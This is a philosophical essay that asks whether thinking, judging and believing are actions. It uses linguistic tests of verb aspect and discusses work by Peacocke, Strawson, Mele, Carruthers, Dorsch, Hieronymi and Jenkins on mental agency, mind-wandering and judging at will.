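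Özyıldız found that "think" can also report a state, an activity or an accomplishment. "Anna thinks that she should invite Brian" can describe a state, but when a question follows "think", the verb phrase always describes a process. If Anna spent an hour thinking whether she should invite Brian, she may not have reached a conclusion, but if it took her an hour to think whether she should invite him, she did.

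Özyıldız attributes this to the clause after the verb. When Anna thinks about who she should invite, she considers inviting Brian, then Carolyn, then Dave. Her thinking has different parts, so it can't be a state. The clause "that she should invite Brian" gives only one possibility, so Anna can go on thinking it without any change from one moment to the next. This explanation fits deliberation well, but it is less obvious that someone who idly wonders whether it will rain considers the possibilities in turn.

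Bondarenko, Luo and Rouillard (2024), in *Thinking Statively and Dynamically*, found the same pattern in Georgian, where "think" combines with questions only when it describes a process. They proposed that the process and state meanings come from a common core, and that the state meaning produces nonsense when a question follows. If this is right, the link between asking oneself a question and being in the middle of a process is more than an accident of English usage.

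Negation provides another test. "I don't believe that it is safe" usually means that I believe it isn't safe. "I didn't judge that it was safe" does not mean that I judged it unsafe, since I may not have considered the matter. Özyıldız, drawing on work by Bervoets and Xiang, holds that only descriptions of states can be read in the first way. "Intend" then belongs with "believe", because people who don't intend to leave usually intend to stay, while "decide" belongs with "judge", because people who did not decide to leave may not have decided anything. However, a verb can fail this test and still describe a state. "Know" is a state verb, but someone who doesn't know that it is safe may not know that it isn't either.

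Mourelatos and later critics also corrected particular tests. Vendler had said that achievement verbs do not take the continuous tense, but "he is winning" is ordinary English. It can be true of a runner who leads for three laps and loses on the fourth, so it describes being ahead, not the moment of victory. Filip adds that almost all achievement and state verbs can sometimes be used in the continuous tense. "Finish" is also a poor test for Kenny's class of performances, which includes both climbing a hill and finding a thimble, because we can finish climbing a hill but can't finish finding a thimble. Among mental verbs, "calculate the total" behaves like "climb a hill", while "judge that it is safe" and "decide to leave" behave like "find a thimble", since nobody can be halfway through either of them.

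Mourelatos replaced Kenny's three classes with events, processes and states, which need not involve people. His main test for events is whether we can count them. "Mary capsized the boat" describes an event because it is equivalent to "There was at least one capsizing of the boat by Mary." Judging passes this test. A referee can judge three times in one afternoon that a player was offside, but we can't say that she believed it three times unless she kept changing her mind. This gives Geach some support against Ryle, because it suggests that we treat judgments as separate occurrences. But it does not show that the referee performs them, since Mary's capsizing of the boat would count as one event even if it was an accident.

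### Verbs of thought and verbs of saying

Vendler later compared mental verbs with verbs of speech. In *Say what you think* (1970), he argued that speaking and thinking have a common object, the proposition. If a man says that the bridge is closed and his neighbour believes him, the neighbour believes what the man said. In *Res Cogitans* (1972), Vendler extended the comparison and revised J. L. Austin's classification of *illocutionary acts*, which are the things a speaker does in saying something, such as asserting, promising and ordering. For example, judging that the bridge is closed resembles asserting that it is closed, deciding to go home resembles promising to go home, and wondering whether it will rain resembles asking whether it will.

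Asserting is clearly something a person does, but judging isn't shown to be an action in the same way just because it takes the same kind of object. The purpose test separates the two. In order to keep his neighbour at home, a man can say that the bridge is closed, but he can't judge that it is. Nor is judging just silent asserting, since he can assert that the bridge is closed without thinking so, but can't judge that it is without thinking so.

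In *Words in thought*, Vendler (1976) concluded that language is a means of expressing thoughts, not of having them, so he did not treat thinking as silent speech. Ryle's argument against inner sentences that are supposed to give outer ones their meaning therefore does not apply to the comparison between judging and asserting. Ryle made another complaint in *Mowgli in Babel* (1974), his review of Vendler's *Res Cogitans*. He admired Vendler's improvements on Austin but thought the book tied thinking too closely to "that" clauses. He objected that on Vendler's account Beethoven and the chess champion Capablanca would not count as thinking, and neither would the rest of us when we translate, compose verse or drive a car. This is a strong objection to a general theory of thinking, but it does less damage to the comparison, since "judge" and "assert" both take a "that" clause.

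In 2011 Jay Atlas challenged Vendler's list of state verbs, arguing that "believe" can be a verb of mental activity as well as a state verb. He compared it with "promise". Saying "I promise" creates an obligation, and Atlas thought that saying "I believe" may express a belief or even create one. He called such uses only "quasi-performative" because "believe" does not behave entirely like "promise", for instance when the speaker adds "for the last time".

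A juror who has wavered throughout a trial and finally says, "All right, I believe her," may well be making up her mind as she speaks, and it would be strange to insist that she is only reporting a state she was already in. Atlas therefore seems right that "believe" has more than one use. But speaking aloud is itself an action, and it is hard to tell whether the juror does anything beyond that. The woman on the bench came to believe silently that her door was unlocked, so the juror's case doesn't show that the woman did anything.

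Özyıldız also suggests that "believe" may have one sense for having a belief and another for accepting what someone has claimed. If Anna believes the vet that her cat is pregnant, the vet must have said so. Turkish uses *sanmak* for background beliefs, such as that the earth is round, and *inanmak* for believing a source. The juror's "I believe her" uses the second sense. Someone can accept a claim at a particular moment, which would explain why "believe" sometimes seems to report an event.

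### What grammar can prove

All these arguments depend on judgments about which sentences sound right, and people's judgments differ. Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025), in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, followed up an experiment in which non-experts had disagreed with linguists, and with one another, about the aspect of English verb phrases. They suspected that people were imagining different situations, so they repeated the experiment and supplied the context. This explained some but not all of the disagreement.

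Specialists also disagree about whether thinking about something is a state or an event. *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification* (2026) describes a scheme for labelling sentence meanings that classes "The cat thinks about jazz" as a state, along with "The cat is black" and, more surprisingly, "The cat is working on catching mice." The linguist Graham Katz, whom Özyıldız quotes, had classed thinking about someone as an event, partly because we can say "What John did was think about Mary." Both classifications may suit their purposes, but we can't tell from the label whether thinking is a process.

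Even when everyone agrees that a sentence is odd, the reason may be unrelated to the kind of occurrence it describes. Filip gives the example "John was intelligent at four o'clock." If John was intelligent all his life, the sentence is true, but it is odd because there is no point in mentioning the time. "Wonder whether it will rain!" might similarly be odd because we seldom have a reason to give such an order. It sounds much less strange for a teacher to tell a class to wonder why the sky is blue.

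Linguists' use of the word "event" doesn't settle the question either. Many of them follow Donald Davidson's proposal that action sentences describe events, which explains why "Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen" implies "Jones buttered the toast". Wellwood (2026) extends the same treatment, unchanged, to sentences about attitudes. Not everyone has accepted this step. Hegarty (2011) explains in *Two Types of Belief Report* that Katz held that belief reports describe no event or state at all, while Hacquard assumed that all attitude reports describe one. Even if Wellwood's treatment is right, it doesn't follow that believing is an occurrence in the way that buttering toast is, because the theory only requires that the sentence describe something, which can be a state.

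Other languages give a further reason for caution. French has no everyday verb form that works exactly like the English continuous tense, so "elle réfléchit" can mean either "she thinks things over" or "she is thinking things over". This doesn't show that French speakers think less actively. Filip notes that the tests differ between languages, though the classes show up in similar ways in many of them. The findings about "think" in Turkish and Georgian deserve more weight than a result that depends on one English ending.

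In *Mental occurrences and terminus verbs*, Rundle (2014) defended the study of grammar against philosophers who had grown impatient with it, especially those interested in psychology and neuroscience. He thought that questions about meaning come before questions about how fruitful or elegant a theory is. This seems right but incomplete. Anyone who looks for judgments in the brain without noticing that "judge" and "believe" differ in aspect may look for an event where there is only a state, or the other way round. But aspect mainly concerns how things are spread out in time, and many things that nobody does on purpose are spread out in time too.

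"Fall" and "sleep" are the clearest examples. A climber who slips is falling, falls for two seconds and stops falling when the rope goes tight. "He fell" correctly answers the question of what he did when the ledge gave way. "Sleep" passes even more of the tests. Someone can be sleeping, sleep for an hour and stop sleeping, and "She's sleeping" is the obvious answer to "What is she doing?" Linguists disagree about whether sleeping is an activity. In *On Davidsonian and Kimian States*, Maienborn classes it with sitting and standing as a state, though one that counts as an occurrence in Davidson's sense, unlike the states that other stative verbs describe.

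The tests that use commands, adverbs and purposes do better at excluding falling. It makes little sense to tell the climber to fall, except on a film set, and he does not fall carefully. But these tests don't exclude sleeping. A parent can tell a child to go to sleep, and an astronaut may sleep in the afternoon in order to be alert at night. Yet the child can only lie down, close her eyes and wait. So a command can make sense even when the person can't do what is commanded at will, but only something else that tends to bring it about. The same may be true of "Decide!" or "Make a wish!"

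"She slept for an hour" is true both of a woman who went to bed early on purpose and of one who accidentally dozed off on a train. The verb and its temporal structure are the same in both cases. If one of them did something that the other did not, the difference must lie in what she intended or controlled, which the verb does not indicate.

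## What makes a mental event something a person does

To explain what intention and control add to a mental event, philosophers usually start from bodily action. For Peacocke, a mental action is an intentional action that a person performs mainly or only with her mind. To act intentionally, she must have an idea of the kind of thing she is going to do and use it to guide what happens. Someone tracing a picture notices when the pen strays from the line and brings it back. Someone reciting the American pledge of allegiance in her imagination can likewise correct a wrong word. If she reaches the end this way, she has recited the pledge intentionally, although nobody heard it. A song stuck in her head may be just as accurate, but she did not intend to go through it and would not go back if it skipped a verse.

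An event can be intentional under one description and not under another. In Donald Davidson's example, a man who comes home and turns on the lights also alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. He turned on the lights intentionally, but he did not intentionally alert the prowler. Thoughts can have unforeseen effects too. A woman may intentionally recall her last birthday party to cheer herself up and then suddenly realise, without intending to, that she never thanked her aunt for a present.

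A mental event isn't a mental action just because an intention causes it. Alfred Mele and Joëlle Proust have both defended causal theories of mental action, but Peacocke objects that an intention can cause exactly the event a person intended without her having done it intentionally. Davidson described a climber who intends to drop his partner, and whose intention makes him so nervous that the rope slips through his hands. Similarly, suppose a man who is afraid of spiders intends to picture one, on his therapist's advice, and the intention frightens him so much that a spider springs to mind before he has begun. His intention caused the picture, but he didn't form it intentionally.

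Causal theorists usually answer that the intention has to cause the event in the right way, but Peacocke thinks it unclear how they could say what the right way is. She also objects that an intention sets a standard by which the person herself counts what happens as a success or a failure, and she doubts that causes alone can explain this. She doesn't argue for this at length, and a causal theorist might reply that having such a standard is just being ready to correct mistakes and to stop when the task is done. Both sides can agree that an intention must guide a mental action and not merely set it off, which is enough to exclude the spider.

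### The content problem

The account runs into trouble over something that seems very simple, which is thinking a particular thought. Upton and Brent (2018), in *Meditation and the scope of mental action*, explain the trouble with the thought that the sun is shining. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. An event is a person's action only if she intends to do that kind of thing, and her intention starts and sustains the event.
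2. What makes a thought the thought it is, in part, is its content. Thinking that the sun is shining is a different event from thinking that it is raining.
3. So if someone's thinking that the sun is shining is an action, she must have intended to think that very thought, and not just something or other about the weather.
4. To intend this, she must already have had it in mind that the sun is shining.
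5. So either she had already had the thought before she set out to have it, or she intended something vaguer and did not intend that thought.

If she had already had the thought, we can ask whether she intended it that time too. If she did, she must have had it in mind earlier still, and eventually we reach a thought that she did not intend.

Bodily action does not seem to face this difficulty. A review of the essay collection *Mental Actions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that there is normally a gap between setting an aim and carrying it out. A woman who has the idea of raising her arm still has to raise it. But if she already has in mind exactly what she aims to think, she seems to have nothing left to do. *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought* (Frankfort, 2024) quotes Galen Strawson making the same point. If a content is already there for someone to consider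 and adopt, Strawson wrote, it must have "just come" at some earlier time.

The argument proves less than it may seem to, because people can intentionally think a thought that they have had before. Upton and Brent describe a kind of meditation in which people silently repeat thoughts of kindness, directing them first towards those they love, then towards strangers, and finally towards people they dislike. The meditator knows what she is about to think, and she thinks it because she intends to. Having something in mind is also different from going through it. The woman who recites the pledge knows the words before she starts, but she has not yet recited them. So the problem is about new thoughts, such as the answer to a puzzle or an idea for a story, which are often the thoughts people most want credit for.

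One answer is that an intention can leave details open. In later work, which Frankfort discusses, Peacocke compares having a new thought to flipping a light switch. Someone who flips a switch uses some exact force, say 1.23 newtons. She doesn't intend to use exactly that force, but she can still flip the switch intentionally. Similarly, someone may intend to call to mind the first name she associates with Nietzsche. When "Friedrich" comes to mind, she has done what she intended, although her intention did not specify that name.

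*Thinking and Mental Action*, from the American radio programme Philosophy Talk, gives the example of someone doing a crossword who thinks of "froth", then "broth", then "cloth". If we ask why she is thinking of these words, she can say that she is considering them as answers to 12 Down. Her intention also affects what she thinks. In Peacocke's example, a woman sets out to think of a possible name for her dog and comes up with "Freddie". She thinks that Freddie is a possible name for her dog, as well as having the word pass through her head, because she had already decided that any first name she thought of would count as one.

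On this answer, it doesn't matter that the woman did not intend to think of "Freddie" in particular. That seems right, but the comparison with the switch is imperfect. The woman controls her finger throughout the movement and could press harder if she wanted to, whereas the name comes to her all at once and she can't change it beforehand.

Lucy O'Brien and Brian O'Shaughnessy instead reject the first step of the argument. They deny that an action needs a separate mental state to guide it, so their accounts do not require an earlier intention that already contains the thought. In *Obsessive Thoughts and Inner Voices*, O'Brien (2013) describes an action, roughly, as a selection from among other options that a person takes to be apt in making it. On this view, if the dog owner silently says "Freddie, perhaps", she acts in selecting that name as fitting, whether or not she had planned to say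 it.

This may seem only to move the problem, because we can ask where the options came from. Frankfort raises a similar difficulty for the philosopher Keith Frankish, who describes people as choosing which questions to ask themselves when they reason. If several questions were already in someone's mind, they had come to her without her choosing them. O'Brien could reply that people often select without first considering a range of candidates. For example, a fluent speaker says "big" rather than "large" without considering both.

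The reply works well for silent speech but not for a forgotten name, since someone who can't remember a name has nothing to select. O'Shaughnessy made a similar distinction. According to the review of *Mental Actions*, he held that when someone tries to remember a name and succeeds, her trying causes a further event, the remembering. When she talks silently to herself, or imagines raising her arm, her trying causes no further event, because the willing just is the acting. If he is right, the content problem does not arise in the same way for everything we call thinking.

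### Strawson on waiting for thoughts

Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, drew a much more sweeping conclusion. He held that we can only prepare for thoughts to come, by concentrating on a problem, calling up a scene again or running silently through some key words, and that "the rest is waiting". He compared the arrival of a thought to the fall after someone jumps off a wall, which is not an action even though the jump is. He applied this to reasoning and choosing as well as to daydreams, and even to imagining a pink elephant, where we specify what we want and then wait for the image to come.

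Strawson relied partly on what thinking feels like to him. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, doubts that this is independent evidence, because Strawson's belief that he does very little in thinking may make his thinking feel passive. Seli cites an experiment by Lynn and colleagues (2014) in which people read essays against free will and then made simple voluntary movements. People normally perceive a voluntary movement and its effect as closer together in time than they are, which psychologists often treat as a sign of a sense of agency. The perceived interval shrank less after people read the essays. Since the experiment concerned bodily movements, it shows only that Seli's suggestion is possible, but that is a good reason not to rely heavily on how thinking feels to one philosopher.

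The more common complaint is that Strawson makes mental action too rare. The bibliography site PhilPapers credits an early version to Buckareff, in 2005. Seli asks what sort of control Strawson thinks we lack. Strawson accepts that our efforts are among the causes of our thoughts, so he can't mean that our intentions have no effect on what we think. Perhaps he means that we don't know exactly what we are going to think. But someone who sets out to divide 288 by 12 doesn't know that she is going to think "24", and if she did, she wouldn't need to do the division. Seli compares this to turning on a washing machine. We know that the clothes will tumble but not exactly how, and we still wash them.

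Strawson might instead mean that we can produce such thoughts only indirectly, by doing something else first. That is often true, but it's also true of much of what people do with their bodies. Upton and Brent reply to the example of the wall with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that what a person does can include the result she intends. If someone jumps off a wall to reach the ground, reaching the ground is something she does by jumping. Similarly, an archer has no control over the arrow once it has left the bow, but if it hits the target, we say she hit it.

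Upton and Brent's main counterexample is meditation. Someone who tries to keep her attention on her breath has to hold it there, notice when it has wandered, bring it back and keep other thoughts out. They concede that all of this might consist of triggering one thing after another, but argue that Strawson would still have overlooked its variety. But Strawson did list maintaining attention among the things people do. The example is a stronger objection to his comparison with the wall, because a meditator who finds herself thinking about sandwiches can return to her breath, while someone falling from a wall can't return to it halfway down.

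Wayne Wu has made a more serious objection, which Frankfort endorses. Strawson counts silently running through key words as a genuine action, but each of those words is also a content that comes to mind. If the arrival of a content is never something we do, then running through the words isn't either, and Strawson loses one of his best examples of mental action. If it is sometimes something we do, he needs to explain why it never is when we reason or imagine. Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, also contrasts Strawson, who called reasoning a "rational reflex", with Jerry Fodor, who thought perception is like a reflex but we have great freedom in how we represent what we think about. Strawson seems right about the moment when a hard-won idea arrives, but he generalises too quickly from it.

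### Seven animals beginning with "g"

Mele (2009) divides what a thinker does from what happens to her more precisely, by distinguishing trying to do something from trying to bring it about that one does it. When Mele wants to remember what he had for dinner three nights ago, the answer doesn't usually come straight away. So he silently asks himself what else he did that day, or starts with last night's dinner and works backwards. He is trying to bring it about that he remembers, and he succeeds if the dinner then comes to mind, although he does not perform the remembering in the way he performs the asking.

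His other main example is a woman called Gail who wants to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g". In Frankfort's version, three come to her at once and then she gets stuck. It occurs to her that she has been thinking only of mammals, so she tries fish, and later insects. If we extend Mele's verdicts to each step of the search, they come out like this:

| Step | Does Gail do it, or does it happen? |
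|---|---|
| She sets her mind to the task and keeps it there | she does it |
| "Goat", "gorilla" and "giraffe" come to mind | it happens |
| It strikes her that all three are mammals | it happens |
| She turns her attention to fish | she does it |
| "Goldfish", "guppy" and "grouper" come to mind | it happens |
| She turns her attention to insects | she does it |
| "Gnat" comes to mind | it happens |
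| Her thinking of seven names, taken as a whole | it happens |
| Her bringing it about that she thinks of seven names | she does it |

The last two rows may look inconsistent, but we make the same distinction in other cases. Someone who sets an alarm clock for six causes herself to wake at six, although waking up is not an action.

The distinction also explains why it matters how a success comes about. Suppose a man tries for ten minutes to remember an old neighbour's name, gives up, and then sees it painted on a van the next day. He has now remembered the name, but he did not bring this about. He would have brought it about if he had gone through the alphabet and the name had come to him at "M".

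Mele therefore agrees with Strawson that the word "goat" coming to mind is not an action anyone performs. But his example suggests that Gail does much more than set her mind to a topic and wait. She changes her approach when it stops working, and she gets the credit for finding all seven names.

Frankfort thinks that Mele concedes too much. He holds that thinking of "goat" is itself an action, because it is part of how Gail carries out her intention. He compares it to walking to a bus stop. A walker doesn't form a separate intention to take each step, but every step is intentional because it is part of a walk she intends to take. The comparison isn't convincing, because Gail can't always produce the next name as easily as a walker can take the next step. She gets stuck, and while she is stuck she can't think of "goldfish" just by choosing to.

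If "horse" had come to mind by mistake, it would have done so in the same way as "goat", and Gail would have dismissed it. She had no intention of thinking of an animal whose name begins with "h". This suggests that she controls the names mainly afterwards, when she accepts or rejects them. Frankfort's view is easier to defend if he means that Gail silently says "goat" to herself as she adds it to her list, because she could have refrained from saying it but not from having it occur to her.

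### Is a wandering mind doing anything?

Gail's search has a goal she can return to. Many thoughts have no goal, and philosophers disagree about whether people do anything when their minds wander. Irving (2021), in *Drifting and Directed Minds*, argues that attention is unguided when the mind wanders. Someone's attention is guided if she would feel pulled back from a distraction. A woman wondering whether she locked her door would feel this pull if she started thinking about lunch. If her mind is wandering, she drifts from the door to lunch and on to her holidays, and nothing seems wrong to her.

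Having a goal isn't enough for guidance. In a 2010 experiment by Morsella and colleagues, people who expected questions about American states first did an unrelated task, and about 70 per cent of them found their thoughts turning to American geography. Their goal presumably influenced where their thoughts went, but they were not using it to keep their thoughts on course. This resembles the case of the man and the spider, in which an intention produces a relevant thought without guiding it.

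*Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* (2024) offers two counterexamples to Irving. In one, someone on a treadmill watches a mildly interesting television programme without distraction from beginning to end. If something had distracted her, she would not have felt pulled back to the programme, so by Irving's test her attention is unguided, but her mind does not wander. In the other, a passage in a novel sets a reader daydreaming about becoming a famous chef. She keeps feeling pulled back to the book but can't resist the daydream, so by Irving's test her attention is guided, but her mind is plainly wandering. The second case is more damaging because most readers have had the experience of feeling that they ought to return to the page without being able to control their attention.

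The paper proposes that mind-wandering is voluntary but passive. A person can let something happen to her that she could prevent, as when she lets someone carry her. Similarly, when her mind wanders, she lets other influences direct her attention, although she could take control again. This would explain how people can let their minds wander on purpose. In laboratory studies, up to 40 per cent of reports of mind-wandering describe it as intentional. Philosophy Talk's *The Power of Thought* points out that someone who lets her mind wander on purpose could tell us what she is doing, and may be doing it to rest her mind.

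Peter Carruthers sees far more activity in mind-wandering. In *Mental actions*, a post about his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, he compares it to strolling aimlessly around an unfamiliar city. The stroll as a whole has no goal, and he concludes that an episode of mind-wandering as a whole is not an action. But each turn into a new street is an action, and he thinks each shift of topic is too. On his account, a brain network assesses thoughts that are not yet conscious. When one of them seems more relevant to the person's concerns than what she is attending to, an unconscious decision redirects her attention to it.

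Carruthers then has to explain why mind-wandering feels passive, and he gives two reasons. First, everyone knows that walking is an action, but common sense has no clear view about whether remembering and imagining are. Second, a person strolling through a city usually knows why she turned, perhaps because a shop sign caught her eye, while the competition that redirects a wandering mind is unconscious. If someone later explains that she thought of Nebraska because she had a geography test coming up, she is interpreting herself after the event. Carruthers concludes that we should not trust introspection about what is active in the mind.

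Carruthers is right that an event can be an action without feeling like one. But Peacocke and Irving classify mind-wandering by whether the person guides it, not by how it feels. A person who doesn't know that her attention is about to move, or why, is not guiding it. The stroller who turns on a whim still turns intentionally, and she could have walked straight on. By contrast, the unconscious assessment Carruthers describes seems to be done by part of the mind, and Peacocke does not count that as mental action.

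Carruthers seems to be using "action" in a broader sense than the others. His book argues in part that many actions don't fit the usual explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, and he often calls these mental events only "action-like". He is free to use the word this way, and the similarities he points to may matter to psychologists. But he does not apply the broader sense consistently. He denies that decisions are actions partly because he thinks they are uncontrolled, yet a sudden shift of attention from the door to lunch hardly seems more controlled than a decision.

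If we judge only by intention and control, we reach almost the opposite verdicts. Someone who lets her mind wander to rest it intends the episode as a whole and could stop it, but she does not intend any of the shifts from topic to topic. Some of what happens between those shifts may still be action. If her thoughts drift to her holiday and she then counts the days until it begins, the counting is something she does, even though she did not choose the subject.

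## Judging and believing

Someone who counts the days until her holiday normally intends to count them, but someone who sees dark clouds and judges that it will rain normally does so without intending to judge anything. Yet we ask people to justify their judgments and blame them for careless ones, which we never do with hiccups. This makes it hard to decide whether judging is an action, and the question is harder still because philosophers disagree about how judging relates to believing.

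Judging is an event, while believing is a state that judging often begins. The woman on the bench did not believe that her door was unlocked when she sat down, but she did once she had judged that it was. Judging can also express a belief someone already has. Dorsch, in *Judging and the Scope of Mental Agency* (2009), gives the example of a person who judges, when asked, that the capital of Ecuador is Quito, although she can't remember how she learnt this.

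Most beliefs don't begin with a judgment. Hacker points out in *Of the Ontology of Belief* that someone who believes that a book cover is red also believes that it is not green, blue or yellow. Hardly anyone goes through the colours one by one. The woman on the bench believed it would bear her weight, but she probably sat down without judging that it would.

According to *The Role of Judgment in Doxastic Agency* (Jenkins 2018), many philosophers think that people can also judge something without coming to believe it. A student may read an ingenious argument that time is unreal, find nothing wrong with it and judge that the conclusion is true, but lose all conviction when he closes the book and looks at his watch. Christopher Peacocke described a harder case in 1998. A woman judges, sincerely and for good reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but the way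 she hires makes it clear that she doesn't really believe it. We could instead say that she believes it but an old prejudice keeps her from acting on it. We would need to know what believing is to choose between these descriptions.

### Judging and saying

Geach thought that we understand judging by analogy with saying. In the Psalms, the fool says in his heart, "There is no God." We report the fool's thought by quoting a sentence, as if he had spoken, though no words need have gone through his mind. Geach thought that we could report judgments in general this way. He also held that "true" applies first to sentences and that we extend it to thoughts.

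The analogy has limits. A spoken sentence takes time and its words come in a certain order, but Geach thought it wrong to look for either feature in a judgment. He criticised the medieval philosopher William of Ockham for taking the idea of an inner language too far in this respect. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the woman on the bench thought of the door before she thought of its being unlocked. This seems right, because if the phone had rung while she was silently saying "I left it unlocked", it might have cut her off after "left", but she would not have made half a judgment.

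Dorsch distinguishes a judgment from the act of forming it, which he thinks is often, and perhaps always, instantaneous. The judgment itself, he says, can last all evening. For example, a diner's judgment that the person opposite is very attractive may stay at the back of her mind and affect everything she says. A judgment that lasts this long sounds more like an occurrent belief, so Dorsch can still agree with Geach about the act of judging.

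### Can anyone judge at will?

Dorsch invites his readers to suppose that Goethe once visited Stoos, a place in central Switzerland. They can do so at once. He then invites them to judge that Goethe once visited Stoos, without consulting a biography or taking a drug that induces judgments. Presumably they can't. This suggests a short argument that judging is not an action:

1. If something is an action, people can do it at will.
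2. No one can judge at will that Goethe visited Stoos, or that anything else is so.
3. So judging is not an action.

Easy cases do not refute the second premise, though they may seem to. Anyone can judge on request that two and two make four, but people judge this because they can see that it is true, not just because they chose to. If they were asked to judge that two and two make five, choosing to would not help. Similarly, a scholar who found an entry about Stoos in Goethe's diary would judge that Goethe had been there, but she would not be judging at will.

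Bernard Williams gave the best-known explanation of the second premise in 1970. He argued that if someone could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know this. She could then hardly regard the result as a belief, because a belief is supposed to represent how things are. The weak point is the step from what she knows about her powers to what she thinks of this particular belief. Jonathan Bennett, who agreed that believing is involuntary, imagined a community whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something and immediately forget doing so. They could know that they had this power and still take each of their beliefs seriously.

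Dorsch raises a different problem for explanations that rely on truth. Even if we ought to form a judgment only if it is true, that doesn't prevent us from judging at will, because people often do what they ought not to do. The explanation needs a stronger claim, such as that nobody counts as deliberately forming a judgment unless she aims to form it only if it is true. But some people deliberately form judgments without this aim. Dorsch borrows two examples from David Papineau. An elderly man avoids all evidence about his risk of cancer so that he can go on thinking it is low. A teenager learns that people with an inflated view of themselves tend to be happier, so he looks for evidence that will make him think too well of himself. Both might get the same results faster through hypnosis.

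Neither the man nor the teenager judges at will, since each has to do something else first. The examples therefore count against one explanation of the second premise, but not against the premise itself. Dorsch explains the premise by how judging feels. We experience our judgments as responses to evidence, even if we have forgotten what the evidence was. When we picture a sunny forest, by contrast, we experience the image as coming directly from our wish to picture it and determined by nothing else. Dorsch argues that we cannot experience a thought in both ways at once, so we cannot experience anything both as a judgment and as something we produced at will.

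But these experiences can mislead us. Dorsch accepts that a judgment caused by a drug would still seem to rest on evidence. He also suggests that the two experiences may exclude each other only because no thought can in fact come both from evidence and directly from a wish. If so, this fact explains why we can't judge at will, and the experiences only make us aware of it.

Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, better explains why wishes can't take the place of evidence. On her account, someone who believes that Goethe visited Stoos has settled for themselves the question of whether he did. Suppose that an eccentric millionaire offers someone a fortune to believe it. The money is a good reason to want the belief, but it has no bearing on whether Goethe made the trip, so it can't help anyone answer the question. If the millionaire offers the same sum for raising an arm, this difficulty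 doesn't arise, because the money does bear on whether to raise it. Hieronymi could say that Bennett's imaginary people don't settle questions at will either, but merely have a very quick way of causing beliefs in themselves.

### Actions that people cannot do directly

The first premise is false as it stands. Sending a letter to Vienna is an action, even though nobody can get a letter there just by choosing to. The sender posts it and leaves the rest to other people. Dorsch argues that forming a judgment can be an action in the same indirect way. If someone takes a drug because she expects it to make her judge that Goethe visited Stoos, she brings about the judgment, just as a murderer brings about a death by pulling a trigger, though neither the judgment nor the death is itself an action.

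Most people influence their judgments less drastically. A woman may decide to settle today whether her car is worth repairing, and go over the mechanic's report to do so. She is active while she goes over it, but the evidence seems to force the conclusion on her. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she may reach no conclusion, however hard she tries. Dorsch takes such failures as a sign that the attempt to judge and the judgment are separate things, of which we experience only the attempt as active.

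So the argument should conclude only that judging is not an action people perform directly, the way they raise an arm or picture a forest. This seems right. People can bring it about that they judge, just as Mele brings it about that he remembers his dinner.

Hieronymi would reply that this leaves out the more important kind of control. *An Anscombean account of doxastic agency* reports that she calls the two kinds "managerial" and "evaluative". We exercise managerial control when we treat our own beliefs like any other object we want to change. In an example from Jenkins, a forgetful man sets his watch half an hour fast so that at eight the next morning he will believe it is half past eight and leave in time for his train. We exercise evaluative control by answering a question for ourselves. If the man sees the station clock and concludes that he is early, he changes his belief about the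 time without doing anything to himself.

Philosophers disagree about whether evaluative control is a kind of agency. One reason to think so is that people are answerable for what they conclude. We can ask the man why he thinks he is early, and we expect him to give a reason, such as what the clock says, and to change his mind if we tell him the clock has stopped. Perception doesn't respond to reasons in this way. In a well-known illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends, and it still looks longer after we have measured it. We don't ask people to justify how the lines look to them, only what they judge about the lengths.

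This is a good reason to distinguish judging from things that merely happen to people. But it doesn't show that judging is an action in the sense that counting or reciting a pledge is. The man did not first intend to judge that he was early and then carry out his intention. Hieronymi herself says that nobody can believe in the way one ordinarily acts.

### Reasoning to a conclusion

Some philosophers, including John McDowell, Quassim Cassam and Ernest Sosa, hold that judging is an action even though nobody can do it at will. Jenkins objects that they must then explain how it can be an action. He thinks we can explain how people make up their own minds without settling whether judging is an action. His explanation has two parts, one about how judging relates to believing and the other about reasoning.

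Many philosophers assume that when someone judges something and comes to believe it, the judging causes the believing. Jenkins finds this hard to reconcile with the point of thinking a question through. Someone who deliberates about whether her car is worth repairing wants to find out whether it is. When she judges that it isn't, she takes herself to have found out. But if her judgment only causes a belief, then when she judges, she hasn't yet found anything out; she has only taken another step and has to hope that the belief follows.

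Jenkins proposes instead that her judging and her coming to believe are the same event. He borrows the idea from Ryle, who pointed out that we can describe one event in thinner or thicker terms. For example, when a man signals to an accomplice by winking, he contracts his eyelid, winks and signals all in one event. Similarly, a couple's wedding is their becoming married, rather than something that causes them to become married a moment later.

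People sometimes judge without believing, which may seem to refute this. Jenkins replies that he is identifying particular events, not kinds of event. Some judgings are comings to believe and others aren't, just as some contractions of an eyelid are winks and others are twitches. This is a good reply, though it may be impossible to tell at the time which kind of judging has occurred. Whether the student came to believe that time is unreal seems to depend partly on what happens after he closes the book, in the way that whether a handshake was the start of a friendship depends on what happens later.

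Matthew Boyle raised a dilemma for such views in *'Making up Your Mind' and the Activity of Reason* (2011). When someone judges that her car isn't worth repairing, either she believes it at that moment or she doesn't. If she does, she already has the belief, so she can't be forming it. If she doesn't, the judging is at most a cause of the belief. Jenkins answers with the case of an employer who can dismiss people just by saying "You're fired." The employee is jobless when the employer says this, but he isn't already jobless, since that would mean he had lost his job earlier. Likewise, the woman has her belief when she makes the judgment, but not before. This answer seems to resolve the dilemma, since the same reasoning would otherwise prove that nothing can ever begin.

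The second part of Jenkins's explanation is that reasoning is an ordinary action. People can decide to reason about something, do it on purpose and stop when they like. Judgments can be parts of reasoning, so when someone reasons her way to a belief, forming that belief is part of something she does, even if it is not itself an action. Jenkins compares this to playing a fast, complicated phrase on the piano. The pianist plays the phrase intentionally, but she may not have decided to play a particular A with her ring finger, and we might deny that this movement is a separate action.

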